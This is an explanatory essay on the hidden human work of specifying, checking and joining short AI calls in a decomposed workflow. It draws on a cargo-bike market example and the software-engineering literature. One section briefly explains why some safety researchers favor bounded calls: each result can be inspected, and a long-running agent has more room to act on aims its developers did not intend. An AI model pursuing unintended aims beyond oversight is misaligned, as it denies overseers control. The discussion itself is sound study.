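# Writing specifications and tacit knowledge: the human work in dividing long tasks among short AI calls

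## What happens when a long task is cut into short AI calls?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes a written instruction and returns a written result. One instruction and its result make up a call, which lasts seconds or minutes. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone passes it on. People who want a model's help with a job of several days can therefore arrange the work in two ways. In a decomposed workflow, they divide the job into many short calls, each with fixed inputs and a fixed form of output, and put the results together themselves. Alternatively, they can hand the whole job to an autonomous agent, a system in which a language model chooses its own steps, uses tools such as web search, and runs until the job is complete.

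When a long task is cut into short AI calls, a person (the decomposer) must divide it, write a specification for each piece (a statement of what the result must be and what limits it must meet), judge the results and fit them together. Comparisons of such workflows with agents often leave out this labor. It is an open question how much labor there is, how much of it anyone can write down, and how skilled the person must be.

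### A market report in twenty calls

In an invented but ordinary example, a maker of electric motors wants to know whether to start selling motors for cargo bikes, and whether to begin in Germany, France or the Netherlands. An experienced analyst would need about a week to collect the figures, read up on competitors and regulations, estimate growth and write thirty pages that end in a recommendation. She decides to do the work with about twenty AI calls.

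Before the first call, she must decide what counts as a cargo bike. Trade associations include pedal-only models, but she excludes them because they are of no interest to a motor maker. She sets the period as 2021 to 2025, picks her sources, and drops two online market summaries because one plainly copies the other. She defines "sales" as the number of bikes sold to riders. Then she chooses how to divide the task. Sales figures divide naturally by country and competitors by company, but each division also determines what information a call will lack. A call that profiles one company has no access to the other five, so it can't compare them. She keeps the recommendation for herself.

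| Stage | Calls | What goes in | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | 3, one per country | Official statistics and association reports | Units, years and page references against the originals |
| Competitor profiles | 6, one per company | Accounts, catalogs, price lists | Whether a claim rests on the accounts or on advertising |
| Rules and subsidies | 3, one per country | Official texts | Dates in force; whether a rule covers the motor or the whole bike |
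| Joint sales table | 1 | The three sets of figures | Sums, gaps, matching definitions |
| Growth estimate | 1 | The joint table, the rules, her assumptions | Whether the estimate follows from the assumptions |
| Section drafts | 4 | The approved results for each section | Every number against the approved tables |
| Consistency check | 1 | The four drafts | Each conflict the call reports, and a sample of passages where it reports none |
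| Summary | 1 | The corrected drafts and her recommendation | Whether the emphasis is right |

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses the term "prompt chaining" for dividing a task into a sequence of AI calls, where each call processes the output of the previous one, with checks in between. In the guide's example, the model writes an outline, the outline is checked against set criteria, and the model then writes the document. According to the guide, this division makes each call easier, but the whole task takes longer.

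### What one instruction has to contain

The call for the German sales figures is among the simplest of the twenty, but its instruction still needs five parts. The goal is to find how many motorized cargo bikes riders bought in Germany each year from 2021 to 2025, for a table comparing three countries. The inputs are two attached documents and the analyst's one-paragraph definition of a cargo bike. The limits rule out estimates for missing years, conversions from revenue into units, and figures from outside the two documents. The output format is one row per year with the number, document and page, or the word "missing" where the documents give no figure. The test of success is that each number appears on the cited page and that another careful reader with the same documents would fill in the same rows.

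If she had typed only "find German cargo bike sales", she might have received revenue, a total that included pedal-only bikes, or a forecast. All of these match her wording, but she would reject every one. Her request would have been underspecified, as most short requests are, including those people make of each other. A colleague who has sat in the same meetings usually fills in the missing details correctly.

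The test of success is the part that varies most from call to call. For sales figures, it is nearly mechanical. For the growth estimate, she can state the rules the arithmetic must follow, but can hardly say what makes an assumption sensible. For the summary, she may have no better test than "the emphasis is right", which she will recognize on reading but could not have spelled out beforehand. Tacit knowledge, which skilled people use without having put it into words, limits how much an instruction can contain.

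### Checking and joining

A few lines of code can do some of the checking, such as counting the rows, confirming that each has a page number and adding up the totals. Anthropic's guide calls such automatic tests between steps "gates". Gates miss other errors. Suppose the French association counts bikes shipped to dealers, while the German one counts bikes sold to riders. The French rows are neat and complete, so they pass. The analyst notices the problem only in the joint table, where France grows by 40% in a year when the other two countries shrink, and she remembers that French dealers were filling their warehouses that year. She now knows that her specification was incomplete, and she has to find another source for France, rewrite the goal in all three instructions to exclude shipments explicitly, and run the calls again.

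*Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a collection of patterns for working with AI, recommends roughly this approach to delegated work: verifying selectively and, when an output falls short of expectations, taking back authority over it and reviewing how the task is structured. It also notes that people who delegate get more done but disengage from the output. An analyst who has disengaged from the French rows is less likely to find 40% strange. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) cites earlier research in which closer supervision, through editing plans and overseeing single steps, could correct errors but added to people's cognitive burden.

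Some problems appear only when the parts are joined. One competitor's profile gives it 30% of the German market, a figure from the company's own accounts, which count pedal-only bikes. The section on market size implies 18%. Both calls followed their instructions. The consistency check can flag the mismatch, but the analyst has to decide which number the client should see and how to explain the other. She also cuts the background on subsidies that appears in three of the four drafts, puts the sections in a logical order, and writes the recommendation, which depends on all of them.

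### The same report from an autonomous agent

With an agent, she might write a single paragraph giving the client, the question, the three countries and the length. The agent then searches, reads, drafts and revises, and returns thirty pages. In Anthropic's guide, workflows follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Part of the market report is open-ended in this way. If one of the six competitors turns out to have been bought last month by a seventh company, the agent can follow the lead, while the workflow can't until the analyst adds a call for it.

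The guide also warns of higher costs and of errors that compound. If each of twenty steps has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, and one error is enough to spoil the result, only about two runs in three will succeed (0.98 to the twentieth power is 0.67). Agents do better than this to the extent that they notice and fix their own mistakes, which the guide lists among the abilities that make them usable. Errors would compound in the same way in a chain of short calls with no checks between them. The advantage of such a chain comes from the checks, and in the market report the analyst does most of them.

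When the analyst uses an agent, the decisions she made before her first call still have to be made, such as whether to count pedal-only bikes and whether shipments can stand in for sales. Either she makes them in her paragraph of instructions, which then gets longer, or the agent makes them during the run and she learns of them only if they show in the finished text. *Human Tool* (2026) tested an arrangement in which the agent planned the work, ordered the steps and kept track of constraints, and asked people for preferences, intent, boundaries and subjective judgment. People who worked this way produced better results with less effort, which is good evidence that humans need not do the planning and sequencing. But the agent still had to ask for much of what goes into the goals, limits and tests in the analyst's instructions, so this part of the work shrank less than the rest or moved to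 a later point.

An agent's tools need specification too. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent to repair real software, they spent more time improving its tools than its main instruction. For instance, the agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths until they changed the tool to require absolute ones. A user who sends the agent a one-paragraph request doesn't see this work.

What the guide calls an orchestrator-workers design falls between the two. A central model splits the task and hands the pieces to other models. The calls may be as short as the analyst's, but no person divides the task, so the design belongs with the agents when we ask how much effort the decomposer's work takes.

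### Why some researchers prefer bounded calls

Some people who study the safety of AI systems would like long tasks to run as bounded calls even where an agent could manage them alone. A person or a program can inspect each intermediate result before anything depends on it. A system that receives two documents and returns five rows also has far less room to act on its own, through error or through aims its developers did not intend, than an agent with web access and a week of work. Anthropic's advice to developers favors workflows for well-defined tasks for commercial reasons, because they are more predictable and because giving an agent many steps requires some trust in its decisions. But a company that can get a similar report from an agent for a tenth of the human effort will probably use the agent unless someone requires bounded calls. A comparison that omits the hours a person spends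 dividing the task makes bounded calls look more competitive than they are.

### Articulation work and hidden labor

The person who divides a long task among short AI calls is doing what sociologists call articulation work. Anselm Strauss set out the idea in *Work and the Division of Labor* (1985), where he argued that once people divide a job, somebody has to fit the pieces together again. A common later definition, from Schmidt and Bannon (1992), is the work of coordinating activities, people, tasks and resources so that cooperative work can proceed. Using AI creates plenty of this work. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) reports a finding by Boulus-Rødje and colleagues (2024) that academics who worked repeatedly with generative AI kept decomposing tasks, monitoring outputs and adjusting their habits to the system's limitations.

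*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999), an article for designers of software that supports cooperation, examines why such labor goes unseen. Star and Strauss write that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". Observers see work through indicators, such as sweat, a finished object or a number in a table, and the choice of indicator determines what counts as work. A consultant who watches secretaries chat may record idleness, although the secretaries are exchanging information that helps their bosses deal with each other. Hospitals routinely threw away nurses' records once the patient had gone home, so the medical file showed little of what the nurses had done. Scientific papers present results and leave out most of the trial and error. Star and Strauss worried most about abstract indicators, which people at a distance use to allocate money without having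 watched the work. A workflow divided into short AI calls produces many such indicators, such as the number of calls, the fee and the time stamps, but none of them shows the afternoon on which the analyst decided what a cargo bike is.

Labor can be hidden because nobody recorded it, like the nurses' care after the files were gone. A stopwatch or a diary would reveal it. It can also be unpriced. The consultancy pays the analyst's salary in any case, so the workflow appears to cost only the fee for twenty calls until someone multiplies her hours by her wage. The hardest labor to recover is the kind that the person doing it does not notice. When the analyst wrote "sold to riders", she may not have felt that she was deciding anything, since she has known for ten years that shipments mislead. Star and Strauss deal mainly with work that others overlook, and in some of their cases only the worker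 can see it. Labor the worker herself misses needs a different method, such as watching somebody without her experience attempt the same instruction.

Large records of AI use capture only part of this. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyzed 249,834 real conversations and found that people mostly kept the lead, and that conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about ephemeral ones. People seem to put in more effort when more depends on the result. Conversation logs record what people typed, but not the reading, thinking and checking against sources they did outside the chat.

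Recording everything would also have drawbacks. Star and Strauss point out that making work visible brings surveillance and paperwork, and that nurses who wanted recognition for their work also wanted to keep their discretion. Logging each small decision would add to the articulation work an analyst already does.

### Two claims about the decomposer

People who have tried to divide long tasks this way often make two claims. One, the labor claim, is that specification is most of the work. On the weak reading, it is most of the work left to the person. Suppose the market report used to take forty hours, and the analyst now spends ten on deciding, writing and rewriting instructions and four on checking and joining the results. Specification is then most of her remaining work but only a quarter of the old job, and the workflow has saved twenty-six hours. On the strong reading, specification takes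 more than half of the original forty hours, because working out exactly what the report should contain was always most of the work of writing it. Short calls could then never save half her time, however good the models become, as long as she does the specifying. Whether a particular subtask takes longer to specify than to do is a narrower question, and the answer may differ for each of the twenty calls.

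The skill claim is that the decomposer must be nearly as skilled as someone who could do the whole task. This skill is mainly domain expertise rather than technical skills such as writing code or building spreadsheets. The cargo-bike case makes the claim plausible. Knowing that shipments differ from sales, that a company's own market share figure needs a second look and that 40% growth is odd is much of what makes someone a good market analyst, and the decomposer used all of this knowledge without writing any of the report herself. A counterargument is that people routinely commission houses, lawsuits and operations that they could not carry out themselves. If the skill claim holds, bounded calls save experts time but do little for anyone else.

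A specification's length doesn't determine how difficult it is to write. A long one could be easy if it only takes patience with definitions and page references, which a careful beginner could supply. But a single sentence about dealers' warehouses could be difficult, because only somebody with ten years in the trade would think to write it.

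## How much of software work has specification been?

Programmers were dividing large jobs into small, precisely specified pieces decades before they could give those pieces to a language model. Many came to believe that deciding what a program should do is most of the work. People who repeat this may mean that specification takes most of the hours, that mistakes in it cause most of the failures, or that it is the hardest part. Any of these can be true without the others. A surgeon may take ten minutes to decide whether to operate and six hours to operate, and the decision may still be the harder part. Someone dividing a task among short AI calls can use the hours to estimate what the workflow will cost and the difficulty to judge who can run it.

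### Essence and accident

Brooks (1986) gave the belief its best-known form in *No Silver Bullet*. He argued that no single invention of the next decade could make programmers ten times as productive, and he used Aristotle's distinction between the essential and the accidental to explain why. The essential difficulties of software lie in its interlocking concepts: the data, the relations among them, and what the program does with them. The accidental difficulties come from how people produce software at a given time, such as awkward languages, slow machines and mistyped symbols. For example, a payroll program must handle a worker who changes jobs mid-month and falls under two pension rules. That difficulty is essential because it remains in any programming language, while the punctuation the language requires is accidental.

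Brooks argued that past gains came from removing accidental work. High-level languages, which let programmers write about operations and data instead of machine registers, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most estimates. Time-sharing shortened the wait for the computer's response, so programmers no longer lost their train of thought. But such gains are limited. If accidental work takes a share *a* of all effort, eliminating it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths, and if *a* is one half, productivity can at most double. The same arithmetic underlies the strong reading of the labor claim, that short calls can never save half of the analyst's forty hours on a market report.

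Brooks had no measurement of *a* to use in the formula. He wrote that conceptual work took most of the time "as I believe", and added that even with a workstation ten times faster, thinking would still be the main activity of a programmer's day. The work he called hard also included designing and testing the conceptual structure, as well as specifying it. Citing him for the view that writing specifications takes most of the hours therefore overstates his claim.

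Brooks was much firmer about difficulty. He wrote that deciding precisely what to build is the hardest single part of the job, and that no other part does so much damage when it goes wrong or is so hard to fix later. In his account, the client doesn't know what he wants, usually can't say which questions need an answer, and has almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. Even a request to make the new program work like the old paper system is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. Brooks thought it impossible for a client, even with an engineer's help, to specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended prototypes, rough versions that do the main job and ignore the exceptions, to give the client something to react to.

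Brooks expected little from artificial intelligence, because the hard thing about software was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". That argument applies to any tool that only helps with the saying, but a language model asked in one sentence for a payroll program also decides how to round, when overtime begins and what to do about a worker with two jobs. These are essential decisions in his sense, and the model has made them for the client, well or badly. The ceiling in his formula therefore applies less strictly to such a model than to a better programming language. How much less depends on how many of those decisions the client would accept, which someone has to check.

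The amount of specification a task needs depends partly on what the client will accept. Brooks noticed that in 1960 the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer would pay another $250,000 for a payroll program tailored to the firm. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 machine couldn't afford that and changed the firm's payroll procedures to suit a program off the shelf. The packages had hardly become more flexible. The buyer had given up some preferences and so no longer had to specify them. An analyst who takes whatever table layout a call returns does the same.

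Brooks also described the conditions under which a program can be generated from a bare statement of the problem, as was already routine for sorting. A few parameters describe the problem, people know many methods of solving it, and there are explicit rules for choosing a method. He couldn't imagine ordinary software meeting these conditions. That forecast has held up poorly, since language models now write much ordinary software from loose requests. But the conditions still seem a sound guide to which subtasks are easy to specify. The table of German sales figures nearly meets them, while the summary for the client doesn't.

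### Specifications that change during building

If clients learn what they want by trying versions, specification can't be finished before building begins. Swartout and Balzer had argued this from the builder's side four years before Brooks, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), against colleagues who wanted a complete specification before anyone wrote code. They gave two reasons. First, an implementation can have limits that force a change in the specification. A stack is a pile of data items from which a program always takes the top one, and in theory it can grow forever. If a programmer builds it as an array, a block of memory of fixed size, it has a maximum depth, which the specification must now mention. Second, implementation can reveal useful features nobody had asked for. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor may reuse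 an existing pattern-matching routine. If that routine accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any letter, the programmer may as well offer them to the editor's users and add them to the specification.

Swartout and Balzer's longer example was the controller of a package router, a machine that sorts parcels. A parcel arrives with a code for its destination and slides down through pipes and two-position switches into one of many bins, while sensors report when it enters and leaves each switch. The controller reads the code and sets the switches. The specification "Every parcel reaches its own bin" is incomplete, because two parcels with different destinations may slide down so close together that a switch has no time to move between them, and one goes the wrong way. Someone must then decide what the controller should do when it can't route a parcel correctly, such as sound an alarm or send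 the parcel to a bin for strays. Few people would notice that question from reading the specification, but anyone building the machine would soon run into it.

The analyst working on French bike sales also discovered the gap in her definition only after the calls had run. Such late discoveries make it hard to count the hours spent on specification. A time sheet that separated specification from implementation would list her discovery under implementation, although her work that afternoon was specification.

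Software teams had produced good work both by writing a specification before building and by making a prototype first. Berry and Wing (1984), two computer scientists who also consulted for industry, proposed that both methods succeed because the real build is the second time someone thinks carefully about the problem. If they are right, the value of a specification lies partly in the thinking it makes people do, and a decomposer who has a model draft her specifications may get the document without that benefit.

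### What the makers know and the documents lack

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, went further than any of them. He argued that the main product of programming is an understanding that the programmers build up, which the specification, the code and all the manuals together still leave out. He called this understanding a theory in the sense used by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if she can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

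His chief example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Under a contract, group B received the annotated code, full documentation, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A, which also reviewed the proposed extensions. In several important cases, group B had ignored facilities that the compiler already had, and that were described at length in its documentation, and had proposed patches that would have ruined its simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Group B finished its compiler, but other programmers later took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the additions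 had made it useless.

Group B had the relevant passages but failed to see that they applied to its problem. Naur argued that programmers know more than their documents contain. They can connect each part of the program with the part of the world it handles, justify why each part is as it is, and fit a new demand into the program in a way that suits its design. Fitting in a new demand depends on noticing that it resembles something the program already does, and he held that no list of criteria can capture such a resemblance, any more than it can capture the likeness between two faces. He concluded that a new team can't recover the theory from documents alone. He advised that if the original programmers have gone, the newcomers should usually throw the code away and solve the problem afresh.

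The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. Naur had two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people who had been there, and he picked them because they had come to seem significant to him. The second was a system of some 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who had worked on it since its design found faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code, while other groups struggled with the documentation. Time spent with the program could explain this difference as much as knowledge that words can't carry, and the same is true of the first case, where group B might have needed only another year.

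Still, the compiler case is closely relevant to short AI calls, which receive only documents and finish before they could learn what group B learned from its reviewers. The same goes for a firm's contractors in another country if they have only the paperwork. Group A conveyed its knowledge by commenting on particular proposals. The person dividing a task among AI calls may likewise convey her judgment mostly by rejecting results and explaining why, which would shift effort from writing the first instruction to checking the work.

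### Where to cut

Someone has to choose the pieces of a program before anyone can specify them. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) uses one small program to show how much that choice matters. The program takes lines of text and lists every rotation of every line in alphabetical order, so that "history of France" also appears as "of France history" and "France history of". A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as a large project and divided it into modules, pieces that separate people could write.

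Parnas found in small trials that most programmers would divide the program by the steps of the process, with modules to read, rotate, sort and print the lines and a master module to run them in order. His alternative gave one module sole control over how the program stores lines. The other modules call it to get a given character of a given word, without any information about where that character is stored. The rotating and sorting modules hide their methods in the same way. Both versions work, and the finished program could even be identical, but they differ in what happens when someone changes a design decision.

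| Decision that may change | Modules to rewrite if the cut follows the steps | Modules to rewrite if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotated lines instead of the lines themselves | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
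| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas's rule was to begin with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to design each module to hide one of them from the rest. Separate teams can also start sooner, because they need to agree only on a few function names and not on elaborate shared tables. But the list is hard to write from the problem statement alone. In Parnas's example, the statement is three or four sentences long and does not mention that a large job may overflow the memory, or that packing characters is a waste of time on a small one. A person knows these things from having seen such programs in use. A specification can also do harm by saying too much. Parnas fixed the order in which the rotated lines must come, and later called this a design error because no other module needed the order and it ruled out a version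 that produced the lines already sorted.

The analyst divided her market report mostly by steps. When the meaning of "sale" changed, she had to rewrite the goal in three instructions. She could have put the definition in a single text attached to every call that used it, but only if she had suspected that it might change. She did this for "cargo bike" because the trade openly disagrees about what the term means, which led her to suspect that the definition might change.

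Parnas had few measurements. He counted the modules a change would touch rather than the hours it would take, and he had tried the second design in undergraduate projects. He called his view that the second design was easier to understand a subjective judgment. AI has also made a badly divided task easier to fix than it was in 1972, because a model can redo twenty pieces overnight. But AI has not made it easier to work out which results a changed decision has invalidated, or to check the new ones.

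### The hours of a verified kernel

The seL4 project did record its effort piece by piece. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the memory and the processor. Klein and colleagues (2009), at the Australian research institute NICTA, wrote an abstract specification of what it must do, a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and the working code in C. They then used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the C code does only what the specification allows. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code are correct.

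| Piece | Size in lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | about 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 5,700 | about 2 person-years |
| Detailed specification, translated automatically from the prototype | 13,000 | 3 person-months, to set up the translator |
| C code | 8,700 | about 2 person-months |
| Proof, with its tools and libraries | 200,000 | about 20 person-years |

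The research group Trustworthy Systems puts the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification at about 25 person-years. The abstract specification accounts for a little over 1% of that. Few ordinary projects prove anything, so it is fair to leave the proof out, which raises the abstract specification's share to 4 of 33 person-months, or 12%. But the team worked out much of the design in the Haskell prototype. If the prototype counts as specification too, the share rises to 94%, and writing the C code is the other 6%. Some programmers hold that a sufficiently detailed specification is already code, in which case records of hours worked can't settle where specification ends and code begins.

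So the claim about hours doesn't hold under the narrow meaning of specification. It does hold for this one project if specification includes nearly everything except typing out the C. The figures also support Brooks on a smaller point, that expressing a settled design in code takes little effort. Most of the effort went into checking. Nine of the 20 person-years for the proof went into tools and methods that others could reuse, yet Klein and colleagues expected that even a second kernel of this kind would need 6 person-years of proof against 2 for the kernel itself. Someone dividing a task among AI calls rarely needs that standard of certainty, and the amount of checking she has to do depends more on the standard she sets than on the length of the task.

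The effort each change required fits Parnas's account of how to divide software well. When the team added a function that combined a few existing ones, designing and building it took a day and adjusting the proof took less than a person-week. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but affected assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on. Re-verifying the kernel after that change took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort.

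### Failures and difficulty

Brooks and the computer scientist Hoare (1996) both wrote from long experience. Hoare called the step from requirements to specification the most crucial in a project and thought that finding a single error there could justify all the effort spent on it. Neither collected failed systems and traced each failure to its origin, which would be needed to show that bad specifications cause most failures.

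seL4 provides a partial count of errors, all from before anyone depended on the kernel. The first stage of the proof, which connected the abstract specification to the detailed one, led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half of these dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. In the C code, student projects and a version for another type of processor had turned up 16 defects before verification started in earnest, and the proof turned up 144 more. That makes roughly 250 repairs to the design and 160 defects in the code, though the two aren't quite comparable, since one design bug may call for several changes.

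Design errors were therefore common, perhaps more common than coding errors, but not clearly more dangerous. The C defects were mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification, and places that nobody had updated after the specification changed, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened it to attack. In one case the hardware reported "no interrupt" with a particular value, and most of the kernel checked for that value, but one line checked for zero. The count also leaves out the failure that worried Brooks most, a system that matches its specification but isn't what its users wanted. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that no proof of this kind can exclude it.

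The proof also required late changes of the kind Swartout and Balzer had predicted. After checking the C code, the team changed the specifications in 34 places to state limits that the implementation had imposed, such as the largest number that can identify an address space. These limits resemble that of the fixed-depth stack, and they arose in a project that took more care over its specification than almost any other.

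The claim about difficulty is the best supported. The first stage of the proof took 8 person-years, and the second, from the detailed specification down to the C code, took less than 3. None of the bugs found in the second stage was deep. The team attributed this to the programmers having worked from a very precise specification that the first stage had already verified. The deep errors were all in the design, including missing checks on user input and overconfident assumptions about what is true while the kernel runs.

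About 80% of the first stage went into invariants, which are statements of what must always hold in the kernel, for instance that every reference it might use points to an object of the expected kind. The team proved more than 150 of them. Invariants record why a design is safe, which is close to the justification that Naur expected to stay in the programmers' heads. His claim looks too strong about what people can write down, since this team wrote down a good deal of that justification. But it holds up as a warning about the effort involved, which was more than 6 person-years for a program of 8,700 lines. The verifiers also still needed to discuss with the designers which parts of the code they could rearrange.

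Person-years of proof are only a rough measure of difficulty, and they combine the difficulty of specification with that of design. Nobody tested how many programmers could have written those 4,900 lines. How managers assign the work is indirect evidence. In the practice Hoare described, the best and most experienced architects must review every part of the specification. The review takes few hours, but it takes them from the people a firm can least spare, so a comparison that values all labor at an average wage will understate the cost of specification.

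## How complete must a specification be for an AI to carry it out?

A client can write a shorter specification if she would accept more of a language model's own decisions. In 2026, programmers argued about how much she still has to write, and two experiments removed parts of instructions to test how well AI systems did without them.

### The case that a complete text becomes code

Gabriella Gonzalez, a programmer, argued in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) that a text precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code or something much like it, such as highly structured English. She was answering people who expect engineers to write documents and leave the programming to AI agents. In her view, describing a program in a document takes the same precision as programming it, and someone who mainly wants the software soon is probably better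 off writing the code.

Gonzalez took much of this from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* in the late 1970s to oppose proposals for machines that would take orders in Dutch or English. The proposals assumed that such a machine would take work off the user. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because the user and the machine also have to communicate, and changing how they do so can add work for both. A formal language has a few simple rules, and following them prevents a great deal of nonsense. In ordinary language, he wrote, it is easy to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

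Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use, but he was wrong about how hard they would be to make. The machines he knew carried out every instruction literally, including obvious mistakes, whereas a language model often corrects a slip. His point about hidden nonsense has held up better. A programming language can reject an instruction to add a date to a name, but a model given two conflicting definitions of "sale" may well return a tidy table without mentioning the conflict.

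Gonzalez's main evidence was Symphony, an OpenAI program that watches a team's list of tasks and assigns a coding agent to each open one. OpenAI published a long English specification with it and suggested that people have their own coding agent build Symphony from it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code. It listed database fields with their types, gave the formula for the delay before a retry, and included a startup routine in pseudocode, which is code in no particular language. Even so, it was only one-sixth the size of OpenAI's own program, which is written in Elixir.

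She then followed the suggestion and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had to prompt Claude to fix. It then ran without error messages but made no progress on a trivial test task, creating an empty project folder. The specification was already long but still not precise enough, and she expected that adding to it would bring it closer to the size of the program itself. She also pointed to YAML, a common file format, which most programs that read it still don't fully conform to despite its extremely detailed specification and its own set of tests.

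OpenAI reported better results. In *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, the Filipino edition of the company's announcement, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) wrote that its agent Codex built the Elixir version in a single attempt and also succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. Neither Gonzalez nor OpenAI ran a controlled test. Gonzalez made one attempt, in a less common language and with another company's agent. OpenAI had a product to promote and didn't explain what it counted as success. Its engineers also used the builds to find and remove ambiguities in the specification, so the text improved with each attempt.

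Working software also came before the document. Symphony's creator recalls in *Building Symphony* that he started from the reference implementation, tried to extract its useful concepts into text, had Codex build from the text in several languages, and fixed the gaps. He says the specification isn't perfect. This sequence is consistent with Swartout and Balzer's account. Symphony is fair evidence that most of a program can be rebuilt in another language from a much shorter text, but it does little to show that anyone could have written that text before the software existed.

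### A specification as a set of programs

The title of Gonzalez's post repeats a claim from a comic strip that programmers had shared for years. Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, disputes the claim itself in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* (2026). He argues that a specification describes a set of possible programs, and code is one member of that set. Adding detail shrinks the set, but the specification and the code remain different things as long as the set contains more than one program.

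Wayne's example is a businessperson who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometers. A command-line script, a phone app and a large web service would all satisfy that request, and the businessperson would reject most of them. Adding "a textbox on a website" excludes many programs but still admits ones that multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. For a race of 26.2 miles, 1.6 gives 41.9 kilometers and 1.609 gives 42.2. A driver planning a trip would accept either answer, but a race organizer wouldn't. Wayne calls a specification sufficient when the person who gave it would be satisfied with any reasonable program that meets it, so whether the same sentence is sufficient depends on who is asking.

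A specification can consist of code without being the program. In The Phoenix Architecture's *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026), the programmer Chad Fowler gives the rule that decoding an encoded message must return the original. One line of code expresses this rule completely, and programs that store the message in quite different formats all obey it. A commenter on the programmers' forum Lobsters, in a thread on *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, raised the larger example of JavaScript. The language's specification is so detailed that at least two projects try to derive a working interpreter from the text, with some success. But it doesn't cover how to reclaim memory that a program no longer needs, which is among the hardest parts of a fast JavaScript engine.

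Wayne includes the word "reasonable" in his definition to exclude a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. *The Specification Spectrum* (Livshits, 2026) contains a more ordinary case. It recommends tests that check a general property on thousands of random inputs, and its sample test for a sorting function checks that no item in the result is larger than the next one. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. Nobody who asked for a sorting function would accept that, and a language model is unlikely to write it. Training on many sorting functions has given the model a strong default, which makes up for the gap in the test.

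Gonzalez and Wayne disagree less than their titles suggest. Wayne writes about what a specification is, while Gonzalez writes mostly about how much work it takes to write a good one. He accepts that programmers will still have to write specifications, because these are often tests or other formal notation, which he doubts nonprogrammers can learn to write. Gonzalez's claim is closest to true where the client would accept very few of the possible programs. Livshits expects a full formal specification of a messy real-world application to be longer and harder to write than the application. The seL4 kernel's abstract specification was shorter than its C code, but more than half as long.

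### Four open choices

Wayne's definition covers every reasonable program in the set, but a client receives only the result that her model returns. In practice, an instruction is complete enough if the client would accept nearly every result that model returns for it. The instruction needs to supply only what the model would otherwise guess wrong.

Suppose the analyst's instruction for the German sales figures leaves four choices open: calendar or financial years, units or revenue, whether to include pedal-only bikes, and sales to riders or shipments to dealers. Suppose also that the model has a 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25 chance, respectively, of guessing what she wants. If the guesses are independent, the chance that the whole result is right is the product of the chances for the choices she leaves open. If the model always follows what she does state, each stated choice counts as 1.

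| What the analyst states | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Calendar years and units | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| No pedal-only bikes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.20 |
| Sales to riders | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.41 |
| No pedal-only bikes, sales to riders | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| All four | 1 |

Stating a choice divides the chance of success by the chance that the model would have guessed that choice. A sentence about riders multiplies the chance of success by four, while a sentence about calendar years multiplies it by 1.1. Stating the two choices the model is least likely to guess raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.81, while stating the two it is most likely to guess raises it only to 0.125.

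A 0.81 chance of success is good for one subtask but too low for a long chain of them. If she gives twenty calls instructions of this quality and checks nothing, all twenty succeed only about 1.5% of the time (0.81 to the twentieth power). For a 90% chance that all twenty are right, each call would need about a 99.5% chance of success. If she checks the results, she will find about four wrong on average, and if she can tell which four, she can add the missing sentences and run those calls again.

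The 1.5% figure also assumes that the twenty calls fail independently, but a model that counts shipments for Germany will probably count them for France too. Shared errors make a perfect set more likely than 1.5%, and adding one sentence to every call can prevent them all. But they are also harder to notice, because the results are consistent. If the 0.25 chance reflects her uncertainty about a habit that the model follows every time, running the same call again doesn't help much either.

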